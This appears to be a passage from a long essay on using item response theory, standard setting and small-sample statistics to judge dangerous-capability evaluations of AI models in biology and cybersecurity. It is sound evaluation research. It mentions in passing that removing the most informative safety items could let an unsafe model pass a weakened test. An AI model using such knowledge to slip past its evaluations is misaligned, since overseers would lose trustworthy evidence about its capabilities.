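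The assumption holds fairly well for ordinary question sets. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) measured how strongly results on pairs of items were correlated after accounting for ability. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, only about 1% of pairs exceeded a common warning level. Dependence between items is therefore a weak objection to using standard IRT on separate virology questions, though it remains a reason not to use it on attack chains.

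AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates a time horizon from short, self-contained cyber tasks, which provides a common scale for part of cybersecurity. It leaves out the cyber ranges because there are only two. AISI adds that it can't tell from this evidence when AI will reach a particular capability threshold or how well models would do against defended systems.

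### Several abilities in place of one

Psychometricians have statistical models for test-takers with uneven skills. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, gives a version with two abilities, in which the log-odds of a pass are

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b

Each θ is one ability, and each a is the item's weight on that ability. Because the two abilities are added, strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. With both weights at 1 and b at 0, a model with abilities of 3 and −3 has a 50% chance of passing, the same as a model with 0 and 0.

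That is wrong for an attack that needs both skills, though it may be right for a question that a model can answer by either of two routes. For such an attack, an evaluator can calculate the chance of success on each skill separately and multiply the two. The first model then has a 4.75% chance (95% × 5%) and the second has 25%. Psychometricians call the additive method compensatory and the multiplicative one noncompensatory.

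To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, an evaluator could estimate a separate ability for each bottleneck and set a minimum for each ability. The model would reach the threshold only if it exceeded every minimum for at least one scenario. The evaluator would drop the minimum for any skill that the actor in the scenario already has.

Researchers have used statistical models with several abilities to analyse AI test results, but not for a published threshold verdict of the kind described above. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applied IRT to a set of planning problems and found evidence for two distinct planning abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors in tests of safe behaviour.

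*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that demanding items tend to need many abilities at once, so the results give little basis for telling those abilities apart. Tests for dangerous capabilities consist largely of demanding items. To separate the abilities, evaluators would have to add simpler tasks that isolate one skill, but threat modellers consider those tasks the least realistic.

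Skills that look similar can also differ. Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model's success at spotting errors inserted into a laboratory protocol is not direct evidence that it can help with a failed experiment. A profile of abilities would show such a difference only if the test contained enough items testing each skill.

### Statistical models for linked items

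For groups of related items, such as questions about the same reading passage, psychometricians use the testlet model. It adds a term to the IRT formula:

log-odds of a pass = a(θ − b + γ)

The new term, γ, measures how much better or worse a test-taker does on that group than their general ability, θ, would suggest. A student who knows a lot about whales gets a high γ on a passage about whales, and the questions on it have less influence on the estimate of θ. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data used a related idea to account for families of similar tasks.

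The testlet model allows for correlated results, but in a chain of steps, one failure rules out all the later ones. A sequential model fits better because it counts only the steps that the test-taker reached. An evaluator would estimate the chance of success on each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, then multiply the estimates. Late steps would have few results, since most runs end before them. The evaluator could collect more by starting some runs with the earlier steps already done.

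A sequential model fitted to test results would estimate the probability of completing the whole attack, with a margin of error. That is much closer to what evaluators need for a verdict than an average number of steps. Murray and colleagues already multiply conditional probabilities in this way, but they take them from expert estimates rather than from a model fitted to test results.

Their work also shows that threat models and common scales can be combined. They built nine cyber scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. They ranked the tasks in two public benchmarks by difficulty and measured a model's ability by the hardest task it could solve, assuming it could also solve everything easier. This puts all models on one scale for each benchmark. In each scenario, they then convert a model's position on that scale into a chance of success at each step.

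The assumption is stricter than IRT's, which allows a strong model to occasionally fail an easy task. The benchmarks also don't cover every step. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), so they used scores on technical tasks instead.

### Who decides where the line is

None of these methods determines how much ability is too much. Licensing bodies have the same problem when they decide how much a nurse must know, and they solve it with formal standard-setting. The best-known procedure, the Angoff method, developed from a footnote in a chapter William Angoff published in 1971.

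A panel of experts describes a borderline candidate, whom the textbook chapter *Standard Setting* calls the minimally competent person. Each expert then estimates the chance that this candidate would pass each item. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates for each item.

Suppose a test has three items with difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, all with a discrimination of 1.5. The panel thinks a borderline model would pass them 70%, 50% and 30% of the time, so the pass mark is the sum, 1.5 items. Under the IRT formula, a model with an ability of 1 would pass 1.5 of these items on average, so the cut-off is θ = 1. Evaluators can keep this cut-off when they replace the test if the old and new tests are properly linked.

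When experts on the panel disagree, their cut-offs differ too. An expert whose estimates add up to 1.8 items would set the cut-off at about 1.37. That difference of 0.37 is nearly as large as the standard error of 0.42 from ten well-chosen items in the earlier worked example. More testing would reduce the standard error but not the disagreement between experts.

A panel that sets a standard makes a policy decision, and the procedure records who made it and on what grounds. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) explains that early work often assumed there was a correct standard for the panel to find. Few specialists would now defend that assumption. With such a procedure, Mowshowitz's question about which results would have changed Anthropic's mind would have an answer before the test began.

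Experienced nurses can picture a borderline nurse because they have worked with many, but nobody has comparable experience with borderline models. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard. Experts would probably do better if the panel asked them about a borderline attacker who has the model's help, since they know where people with little training go wrong.

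Murray and colleagues did something close to this for a ransomware attack on a small business. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how likely the attacker would be to succeed at each step, given the hardest benchmark task that the attacker's AI model could solve. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. The experts went from a score to a level of risk, the reverse of an Angoff panel, which starts from a borderline candidate and arrives at a score. A regulator who had chosen a maximum risk could use their estimates to find the corresponding cut-off score.

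The exercise also showed how demanding this is. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, with reasons and ranges, for this one scenario. Such a process takes weeks or months. One expert gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard. Another estimated that AI help would cut a risk factor to a third of its level without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

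OpenAI made a simpler attempt at the same thing when it surveyed 14 outside experts to help set cut-offs for its newest biology tests. A developer can also fix the meaning of a score in advance without a full panel. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, includes sample wording that treats a score below 60%, a threshold taken from the score of human novices, as strong evidence against a dangerous ability. A higher score is only weak evidence for the ability and leads to more testing. Interpreting scores this way suits an easy test, because a model that fails it is unlikely to manage the real task.

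Licensing bodies can also use the contrasting-groups method, which *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025) lists among the older methods. They test people already known to be competent and others known not to be, and set the pass mark where it best separates the two groups. This could work in cybersecurity, where evaluators can safely check which models break into hardened practice systems. In biology, the competent group would be models that have helped to make a weapon, and evaluators can't wait for such models to exist.

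### The same model with a bigger budget

An ability score describes a test-taker, but elicitation can change the test-taker. The same AI model may complete tasks it failed before if it is given better prompts, more tools or more compute.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks while varying how many tokens (pieces of text) the models could process. Larger token budgets raised scores a great deal in cybersecurity and mathematics. On a set of health questions, however, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

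A model's position on a common scale can depend on its token budget. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the current frontier, the same change raised the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The trend in horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

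The error from a token limit is harder to correct than a constant one because it varies with the task and the model. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models make better use of a large number of tokens, so the limit also hides more of their ability.

AISI nevertheless keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its published trend because, without it, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. Evaluators giving a verdict need to avoid such underestimates, because a developer that underestimates a model may release it without the necessary safeguards.

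Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter emphasizes the difference between success on the first try and success in any of several tries. Suppose the two models in the table above get five tries at each step and can tell when one has worked. If the tries are independent, the uneven model's chance of completing the attack rises from 6.6% to 41%, and the even model's from 22% to 99%. Real gains would be smaller, since a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. They also depend on feedback, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit worked, while a novice in a laboratory may not know for weeks.

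Statisticians can include these conditions in the analysis. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split ability into one part for the AI model and one for its scaffold:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

A model with an ability of 1.0 in a scaffold worth 0.5 has an even chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 1.5. The method can predict results for an untested pairing if the data include the model and the scaffold in other pairings. A newly trained frontier model is not in the data, so evaluators have to test it in at least one scaffold first. The formula also assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, an assumption that would fail for token budgets because newer models gain more from them.

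A more flexible solution is to treat each combination of model and conditions as a separate test-taker, as the study of planning abilities did. This produces a curve showing ability at each budget, which is how McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report capability. AISI now tests models at several budgets.

Evaluators can then use the threat model to choose which part of the curve to use. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at large budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and results at small budgets about misuse by people with less money. For a threshold about novices, evaluators could look at the model's ability at a budget a novice could afford. For a threshold about state-backed groups, they would have to keep raising the budget until the curve flattened or they ran out of money.

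## Does secrecy about hazardous test items stand in the way?

People outside an evaluation team need item-by-item results to fit such statistical models to dangerous-capability tests, and evaluators rarely publish those results. Evaluators have good reasons to keep their questions secret, but most psychometric methods need only the results, which evaluators can separate from the questions.

### Why evaluators withhold items

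Some items are hazardous in themselves. A question about why a step in growing a pathogen failed reveals that the step exists and tends to fail, and the answer key explains how to fix it. A test built around bottlenecks is also a list of what an attacker would have to learn. Governments classify much of what they know about nuclear weapons, so a developer's staff may not be allowed to read items based on it.

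Evaluators also hide items so that models can't learn the answers in training, which is why Scale AI keeps the DualChem questions private. METR labels some of its software tasks by how exposed they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* lists four labels, ranging from one for tasks that only METR has seen to one for tasks whose public solutions look easy to memorise.

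Other items are commercially sensitive. The 41 faults in OpenAI's debugging test come from its own research experiments, so publishing them could show competitors what the company had been trying.

### What a statistical model needs

The effect of secrecy depends on what the evaluator withholds.

| What outsiders receive | What they can estimate | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| One summary score per test | A capability index that treats each test as a single item | Which items produced the score, and whether any are faulty |
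| A pass-or-fail record for each item, with coded item names | Difficulty, discrimination, ability and margins of error | What the items measure, and whether the answer key is right |
| The text of the items and the models' answers, with the record | All of the above | Whether success would carry over to a real attack |

To fit an IRT model, software looks for the difficulties, discriminations and abilities that make this sum as large as possible:

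Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)]

The sum runs over every cell of the response matrix, where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the chance of a pass under the IRT formula. If P is 82%, a pass adds −0.20 and a failure adds −1.71, so the software favours values that make the actual results likely. The sum doesn't include the text of the questions, so an evaluator can rename a pathogen question "K17" and get exactly the same estimates.

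The table doesn't have to be complete either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ReEval* is a public table of ones and zeros for 183 language models and 84,327 items, and only 37% of its cells are filled. Items that belong together, such as the steps of one attack, need a shared group code so that the statistical model can allow for their dependence. Forecasting from task demands is harder to do in secret, because someone has to read each task to rate what it requires. But the holder of the items could do the rating and publish only the numbers.

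Summary scores are much less informative than item-level results, because they don't show which items a model passed. They are still enough for a capability index, so Anthropic could build its own largely from internal benchmarks without disclosing any questions.

A coded table can't show why the results look as they do. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from bAbI, an old reasoning test with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. An analysis of which items models tended to pass together found three clusters. Almost all the answers in one cluster were "wolf", almost all in another were "sheep", and those in the third were mostly "mouse" and "cat". Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animal they tended to name, although the test was supposed to measure deduction. A coded table would have shown the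 clusters, but nobody could have explained them without reading the questions and answers.

Secrecy also complicates the search for faulty items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the results of 114 models on 20,986 items to fit an indicator of wrong answer keys. The paper also labelled items as correct, mislabelled or subjective, but used those labels only to check the indicator. An outsider with a coded table of results could therefore fit the indicator and tell the evaluator which items to recheck, but the evaluator would have to recheck them.

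### Who lacks the data

OpenAI has the questions and results for its biology tests, and SecureBio has years of answers from models and experts. Neither needs anyone's permission to fit an IRT model, so secrecy can't directly explain why they don't report one. But an organisation's own security rules may limit who can do the analysis. METR (2026) assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and under such rules the staff who know the statistics may not have access to the most sensitive tests. A coded table would help in that case too.

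Secrecy hinders outside researchers much more than it hinders evaluators, but that can affect evaluators indirectly. Without results to analyze, outside researchers can't develop a biology equivalent of the Epoch Capabilities Index for companies to adapt, as Anthropic did with the original.

Outsiders have been able to analyse and debate METR's time horizon because they have its results, even though METR keeps some of its tasks private. Its paper, first released as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), points to a public repository for reproducing the figures. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis and Moss's comparison of growth curves both used METR's results. The task contributor who described the four exposure labels used those labels to examine whether memorised tasks had distorted the trend, and one version of the analysis moved a forecast to mid-2039. One of METR's researchers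 replied that the filtering had probably removed the easiest tasks and made the trend noisier.

Secrecy also makes it hard to compare organisations' test results, because sharing hazardous items to link two tests is risky. But both organisations could run the same public AI models in the same scaffold and exchange tables of results. The tables would have to name the models but could identify the items only by code. At present, OpenAI mostly compares a new model with its own previous ones, which doesn't link its tests to anyone else's.

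### Anthropic's redactions

The most heavily redacted evidence of 2026 concerned training methods and research progress, not hazardous questions. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample tasks with their marking guides, and historical data on training efficiency, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the roughly 100-page report. METR kept the right to disclose what access it had, that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether its findings depended on that material.

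Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks to further progress. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat: *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

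That safety argument is plausible, but redacting also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and readers can't tell which motive led to any given redaction. Infobae reports that METR admitted the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

The redactions left the capability index in. METR published its estimate of the acceleration with a confidence interval, and Mowshowitz suggests that the public argument is only the part METR was allowed to make. An index is relatively easy to publish because it shows how fast models are improving without showing how the company improves them. In this case, secrecy made a psychometric method more prominent in the public evidence.

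Other METR reviews left out much less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. For the GPT-5 evaluation, Lucas Sato of METR listed what was left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of it affected the conclusions.

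A report can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on, but METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability, and only summarised that evidence. Readers may not realise how much is missing from a summary, because it doesn't mark omissions the way a redaction does.

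### Publishing the results without the questions

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish item-level data by default. Every test run already produces this data, which evaluators usually discard once they have the total score, so releasing it would require some formatting and checking but no new runs. To show this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

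The proposed archive would include the text of the items and the models' responses. For a hazardous test, a good response may be more dangerous than the question, so only the scores could be released. The proposal allows for this because it covers data only where release is legally and ethically feasible.

In response to the worry about training data, the researchers argue that developers can filter out test questions more easily if they know what the questions are. They also suggest holding back some items, giving access only to verified researchers, and publishing items after a delay, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work in practice.

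Delaying the release of test items helps prevent models from training on them, but it does little about hazardous knowledge. A question that helps someone grow a pathogen is still dangerous a year later, so biology items would need permanent restrictions. Evaluators could eventually publish many cyber items, because an exploit loses much of its value once most users have installed the patch. They could publish a coded table without waiting, since it contains nothing a model could memorise.

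Tests for people show that such a compromise can last. The OECD runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and keeps many of the questions secret so that it can reuse them. But it publishes students' scored answers under item codes, along with technical reports that list the item parameters. It also publishes sample questions and a description of what the test is meant to cover, so outsiders have some idea what the codes stand for. A biology evaluator could publish sample questions about harmless organisms that require similar skills, provided it showed that they are about as hard for models as the secret ones.

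Researchers have used the official published IRT parameters of ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, to place language models on the same scale as human candidates. They also had the questions, so they could test the models themselves. With a secret biology test, the evaluator would have to run the new model, but outsiders could use the published parameters to calculate its ability from the coded results.

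### What could still leak

PISA's table has hundreds of thousands of anonymous students, whereas a table of AI models has perhaps a few dozen rows, and each model may be commercially important. Developers could use codenames, as METR's report on Anthropic did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's report calls three unreleased systems Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and gives the months when their training ended. Anyone who knows a later model's training dates may be able to guess which codename it had.

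The answers can also identify a model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use "response fingerprints", characteristic patterns of answers, to detect when a model's behaviour has changed. Similar patterns could be used to match a codenamed model to a public one if both appear in tables with the same item codes. Changing the item codes for every release would make this harder but would also prevent outsiders from linking the tables.

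Someone could also try to identify a test item from a table of results. If the table covers 20 public models, each item has a column of 20 passes and failures, and about a million different columns are possible. A person who suspected that a particular question was in the test could put it to the same models and look for a matching column. In practice, many columns would look alike, because strong models pass most items and weak ones fail most of them. The person would also need to have the question already, so a match would confirm a suspicion without revealing new hazardous knowledge. Detailed category labels are a bigger risk, because they could show an attacker which model is best at each step.

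For a test with only two tasks, like Anthropic's long-form virology evaluation, a coded table would be nearly pointless.

### Secure calibration and audit

Several organisations could instead give their items to one secure body, which would run them all on the same models and publish the parameters. This would produce the best common scale, because the body could also check for duplicates and faulty answer keys. But storing everyone's hazardous questions in one place would give thieves a single target.

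Attackers already take an interest in evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had mistakenly exposed. The consequences were limited, but METR treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Leaving the items where they are and exchanging only coded tables avoids this risk but makes it harder to check the items thoroughly. Either way, an outside tester who runs a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there.

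An independent auditor can check what a coded table leaves out. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk, and METR asked for further non-public evidence (METR, 2025). According to KSL, METR did a similar review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that the public version understated how much progress was accelerating, which it could not have said with confidence without seeing the private evidence.

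An auditor of a biology test could read the items, confirm that they match the threat model, and rerun the statistics. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, who depends on the developer for access. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they supply it with access and computing credits. An audit agreement could reduce the need for trust by letting the developer redact item text while guaranteeing that the coded results are published.

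### What a public substitute measures

Outsiders can also analyse public tests that stand in for the secret ones. WMDP is a set of questions about knowledge that people could misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analyses WMDP and 15 other benchmarks, using results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions. It uses a version of IRT that estimates several abilities for each model. The researchers gave the software no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The analysis found two main abilities, which they identified as general reasoning and safety.

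WMDP scores chiefly track general reasoning, with a correlation of −0.89, and show no significant correlation with safety. The correlation is negative because Ai2 counts refusing or failing to supply dangerous knowledge as the desired result, so models that reason better score lower. It is slightly stronger than the 0.81 correlation for GPQA, a science test that people use to measure general reasoning. Squaring −0.89 gives 0.79, so general reasoning accounts for about 79% of the variation in WMDP scores between these models.

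This doesn't prove that hazardous knowledge is just general ability. WMDP was the only one of the 16 benchmarks that tested such knowledge, and a method that finds abilities shared by many benchmarks would probably miss one that mattered only for WMDP. Ai2 warns that the method could find different abilities with a different mix of benchmarks. The models also all date from March 2025 or earlier.

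Openness also carries a risk. Ai2 points out that anyone who knows which safety questions are most informative could remove them and leave a weaker test that an unsafe model would pass. It considers the transparency worth that risk, partly because existing tools already make this possible. If the test were secret, outsiders couldn't remove questions, but the organisation that holds them could, and a published list of item codes and parameters would make any removal easier to notice.

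Developers could also check how strongly their own secret tests correlate with general ability. If a secret biology test correlates with it as strongly as WMDP does, a public capability index predicts most of the differences between models' scores on that test. The remaining differences would be more interesting, and a developer could look for them without publishing any questions.

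## Are there too few tasks and too few models for the statistics?

Ai2 had 100 models and more than 34,000 questions for its analysis. Dangerous-capability evaluators usually have far fewer of both. The CyBench matrix covers eight models and 40 tasks. Terminal-Bench, a set of system administration tasks that Stanford AIMS Lab lists, has 89 tasks. OpenAI has 22 challenges based on its internal software, and Anthropic's long-form virology evaluation has two tasks.

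A model's ability is uncertain if it has attempted only a few tasks, and a task's difficulty and discrimination are uncertain if only a few models have attempted it. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) reports simulations that varied the number of tasks and the number of models separately. The error in the ability estimates shrank with the square root of the number of tasks, and the error in the task estimates shrank with the square root of the number of models. Halving the first error therefore takes four times as many tasks, and halving the second takes four times as many models.

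### What twenty tasks can show

Suppose a model passes 12 of 20 independent tasks. Its pass rate is 60%, but a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 39% to 78%. With the same pass rate on 80 tasks, the interval would be about 49% to 70%.

These figures come from the Wilson formula, in which p is the pass rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

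(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Evaluators who report error bars mostly use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on having enough tasks for the pass rate to follow a bell curve. For 12 passes in 20, it gives 39% to 81%, which is close enough to the Wilson interval. But if the model fails all 20 tasks, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never succeed, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 16%.

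Results near zero are common on the hardest cyber tests. GPT-6.2 Astra solved none of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20% on challenges of that kind.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such formulas on 80,000 simulated datasets with known success rates. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, a modest error that grows with fewer questions. When questions came in related groups, the standard correction for grouping didn't fix the problem on small datasets. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for single tests and Bayesian methods for grouped questions.

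Without local independence, each task is also worth less. *Enough is enough*, a post on measuring the diminishing returns to adding benchmark items, corrects for this with a deflation factor. A standard approximation for groups of m tasks with a correlation of ρ within each group is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families, an average of about 2.9 tasks per family. If results within a family correlated at 0.5 (an invented figure), the 228 tasks would provide about as much statistical information as 117 independent ones.

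### Ruling out rare events

If a model completes 300 independent tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be close to 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). This fits METR's estimate that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, which is more than METR has across all lengths.

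Even 300 tasks per band may be too few. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% is more than 99% reliable, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure.

The tasks also have to be nearly free of errors. METR's author points out that if 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Few tests have error rates that low. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contain errors.

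A model that fails all 300 tasks in a dangerous-capability evaluation could still succeed 1% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Evaluators are unlikely to build enough long tasks to rule out a success rate that low, so they have to rely on other evidence, such as how close the failed attempts came to succeeding.

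### Why METR's error bars grew

METR's original suite had only about 170 tasks because METR put quality ahead of quantity. The newer suite has about 230, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Its shortest task takes people one second, and its longest takes between 20 and 30 hours.

METR's 95% intervals have often extended by a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

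The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 was close to saturating the suite. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs results from both shorter and longer tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the longest tasks METR had, so METR had little data on where its success rate falls below half. Many shorter tasks still limited how low the estimate could go. The upper end of the interval is therefore more than five times the estimate, while the lower end is a little under half of it.

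A rough formula shows how many tasks METR would need. If n tasks lie near the horizon and the curve has slope β, the 95% interval stretches in each direction by a factor of about

2^(3.92 / (β√n))

With β = 0.6, as in the earlier examples, 43 tasks near the horizon give a factor of two, and ten tasks give a factor of about four. A single task can also change the estimate a lot when there are so few. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours (the figure he remembered) to something like 8 or 20.

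Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and one attempt at each of 43 such tasks would cost at least $344,000. A frontier developer could easily afford that. Lee thinks the harder part would be finding experienced programmers who can spend several weeks on a single task.

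A better curve would help much less. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. That would reduce a 12-hour horizon to about 8 hours, which is well inside the existing interval. The choice of curve matters more for the 80% horizon, which the alternatives raise by up to 100%.

METR's intervals show how much an estimate might vary with a new set of tasks of the same kind, but not with a different kind of task. When METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the drop to the new tasks probably having a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

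Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate estimates, because all the models attempt the same tasks and an unusually easy set raises all their scores. This helps an evaluator who wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one, but not one checking a model against a fixed cut-off, because the cut-off stays the same even when the tasks happen to be easy.

### Too few models to calibrate the tasks

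Estimating an item's difficulty works the same way as estimating a model's ability, with the roles of items and models swapped. In the earlier worked example, ten items at a model's level gave a standard error of 0.42 for its ability. Ten models at an item's level give the same standard error for its difficulty, provided the evaluator already knows the models' abilities and the item's discrimination. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 180 such models, and more in practice because many of the models would be much too weak or too strong for the item.

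Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying the same model again doesn't create another test-taker. Closely related models may not add much either. When the researchers analysed 6,544 model entries on MMLU, the models derived from Mistral formed a separate band on one subject's graph of ability against average score. A developer that calibrates its items on successive versions of its own model probably has fewer distinct test-takers than versions.

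Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty. Suppose four models with abilities of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 attempt an item with a difficulty of 0, and only the two stronger ones pass. The IRT formula gives this result a probability of 21% if the item's discrimination is 1, 61% if it is 3, and 99% if it is 10. A steeper curve always fits better, so the software raises its estimate without limit. But an ordinary item with a discrimination of 1 would produce the same result about one time in five.

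Clean splits become rarer with more models, but they still occur by chance on some items in a large test. An evaluator who picks the items with the highest estimated discrimination will tend to pick those items.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect with a split-half check. They randomly divided their models into two groups, fitted an IRT model to each, and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one group. In the other group, those items kept an average of only 28% of their estimated discrimination on the refusal benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. These drops occurred with up to 192 models, far more than most dangerous-capability evaluators have.

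An item's information depends on the square of its discrimination, so an item that keeps 28% of its discrimination has at best about 8% of the information the evaluator expected. An adaptive test built on such items would stop too early and report a margin of error that is much too small.

### What regularisation does

Regularisation makes the software start from an assumption, called a prior, about which values are plausible, and move away from it only as far as the data justify. Suppose the prior is that 95% of items have a discrimination between about 0.4 and 2.7. The estimate for the item that split four models cleanly then settles at about 1.3 instead of rising without limit, because four results are too little evidence for an extreme value.

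Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used priors of this kind for discrimination and for a quantity closely related to difficulty. With these priors, the top 25 items in the split-half check kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. That is a large improvement, but an item that keeps 68% still has less than half the expected information. Regularisation also underestimates the discrimination of items that really do separate models sharply. For a safety test, this is usually better than overestimating it, because it leads to a longer test rather than false confidence.

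The settings have to be chosen carefully. In March 2026 METR corrected a regularisation mistake that had affected its time horizons. This may be why Becker remembered a higher figure for Opus 4.6 than the 12 hours Lee reports.

Other parts of the software can fail too. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks and compared four estimation tools:

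- marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, which finds the item values that make the results most likely while averaging over the abilities the models might have;
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of plausible sets of values;
- variational inference, a faster approximation to the same thing;
- a neural pseudo-Siamese estimator, which trains a neural network to predict passes and failures and reads the abilities and item values from it.

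Classical tools could become too slow to use on very large benchmarks. The tools that worked at that size could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

Item response theory (IRT) models can be fitted quickly enough for dangerous-capability tests. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) collected answers from about 100 language models, which took about 280 hours of GPU time, and then fitted 159 IRT models in less than one hour of CPU time. Unreliability is a more serious problem, because evaluators have few models and the abilities of those models can be far from a bell curve. For example, on the 22 challenges based on OpenAI's software, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one and its successor solved ten.

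A small evaluator can therefore use the slower classical methods and has little reason to use the neural one. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds margins of error to the neural estimator and reports that earlier work with that estimator gave only single best estimates. Evaluators need those margins to reach a verdict when a result is close to a threshold.

### Getting more from each model

Evaluators can also get more information from the models they have. On multiple-choice questions, they can see the probability that some models assign to the correct option. Two models may both answer correctly when one gives that option a 90% probability and the other 40%, a difference that pass/fail scores miss. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, which started with 100 models scored only as pass or fail, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100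 with pass/fail scores.

This works less well for frontier models. Many companies don't give outsiders the probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no single probability for its answer. Attacks lasting many hours have no answer options. Partial credit for steps completed, as in ExploitBench, may be the nearest equivalent.

Evaluators could also estimate a task's difficulty without testing other models on it. METR does this by timing people on the task. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) trains a model to predict a question's difficulty from its content. Human experts could also serve as extra test-takers (OpenAI had 36 for its virology test), but only if the questions that are hard for people are also hard for models.

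### Why small samples can favour a model

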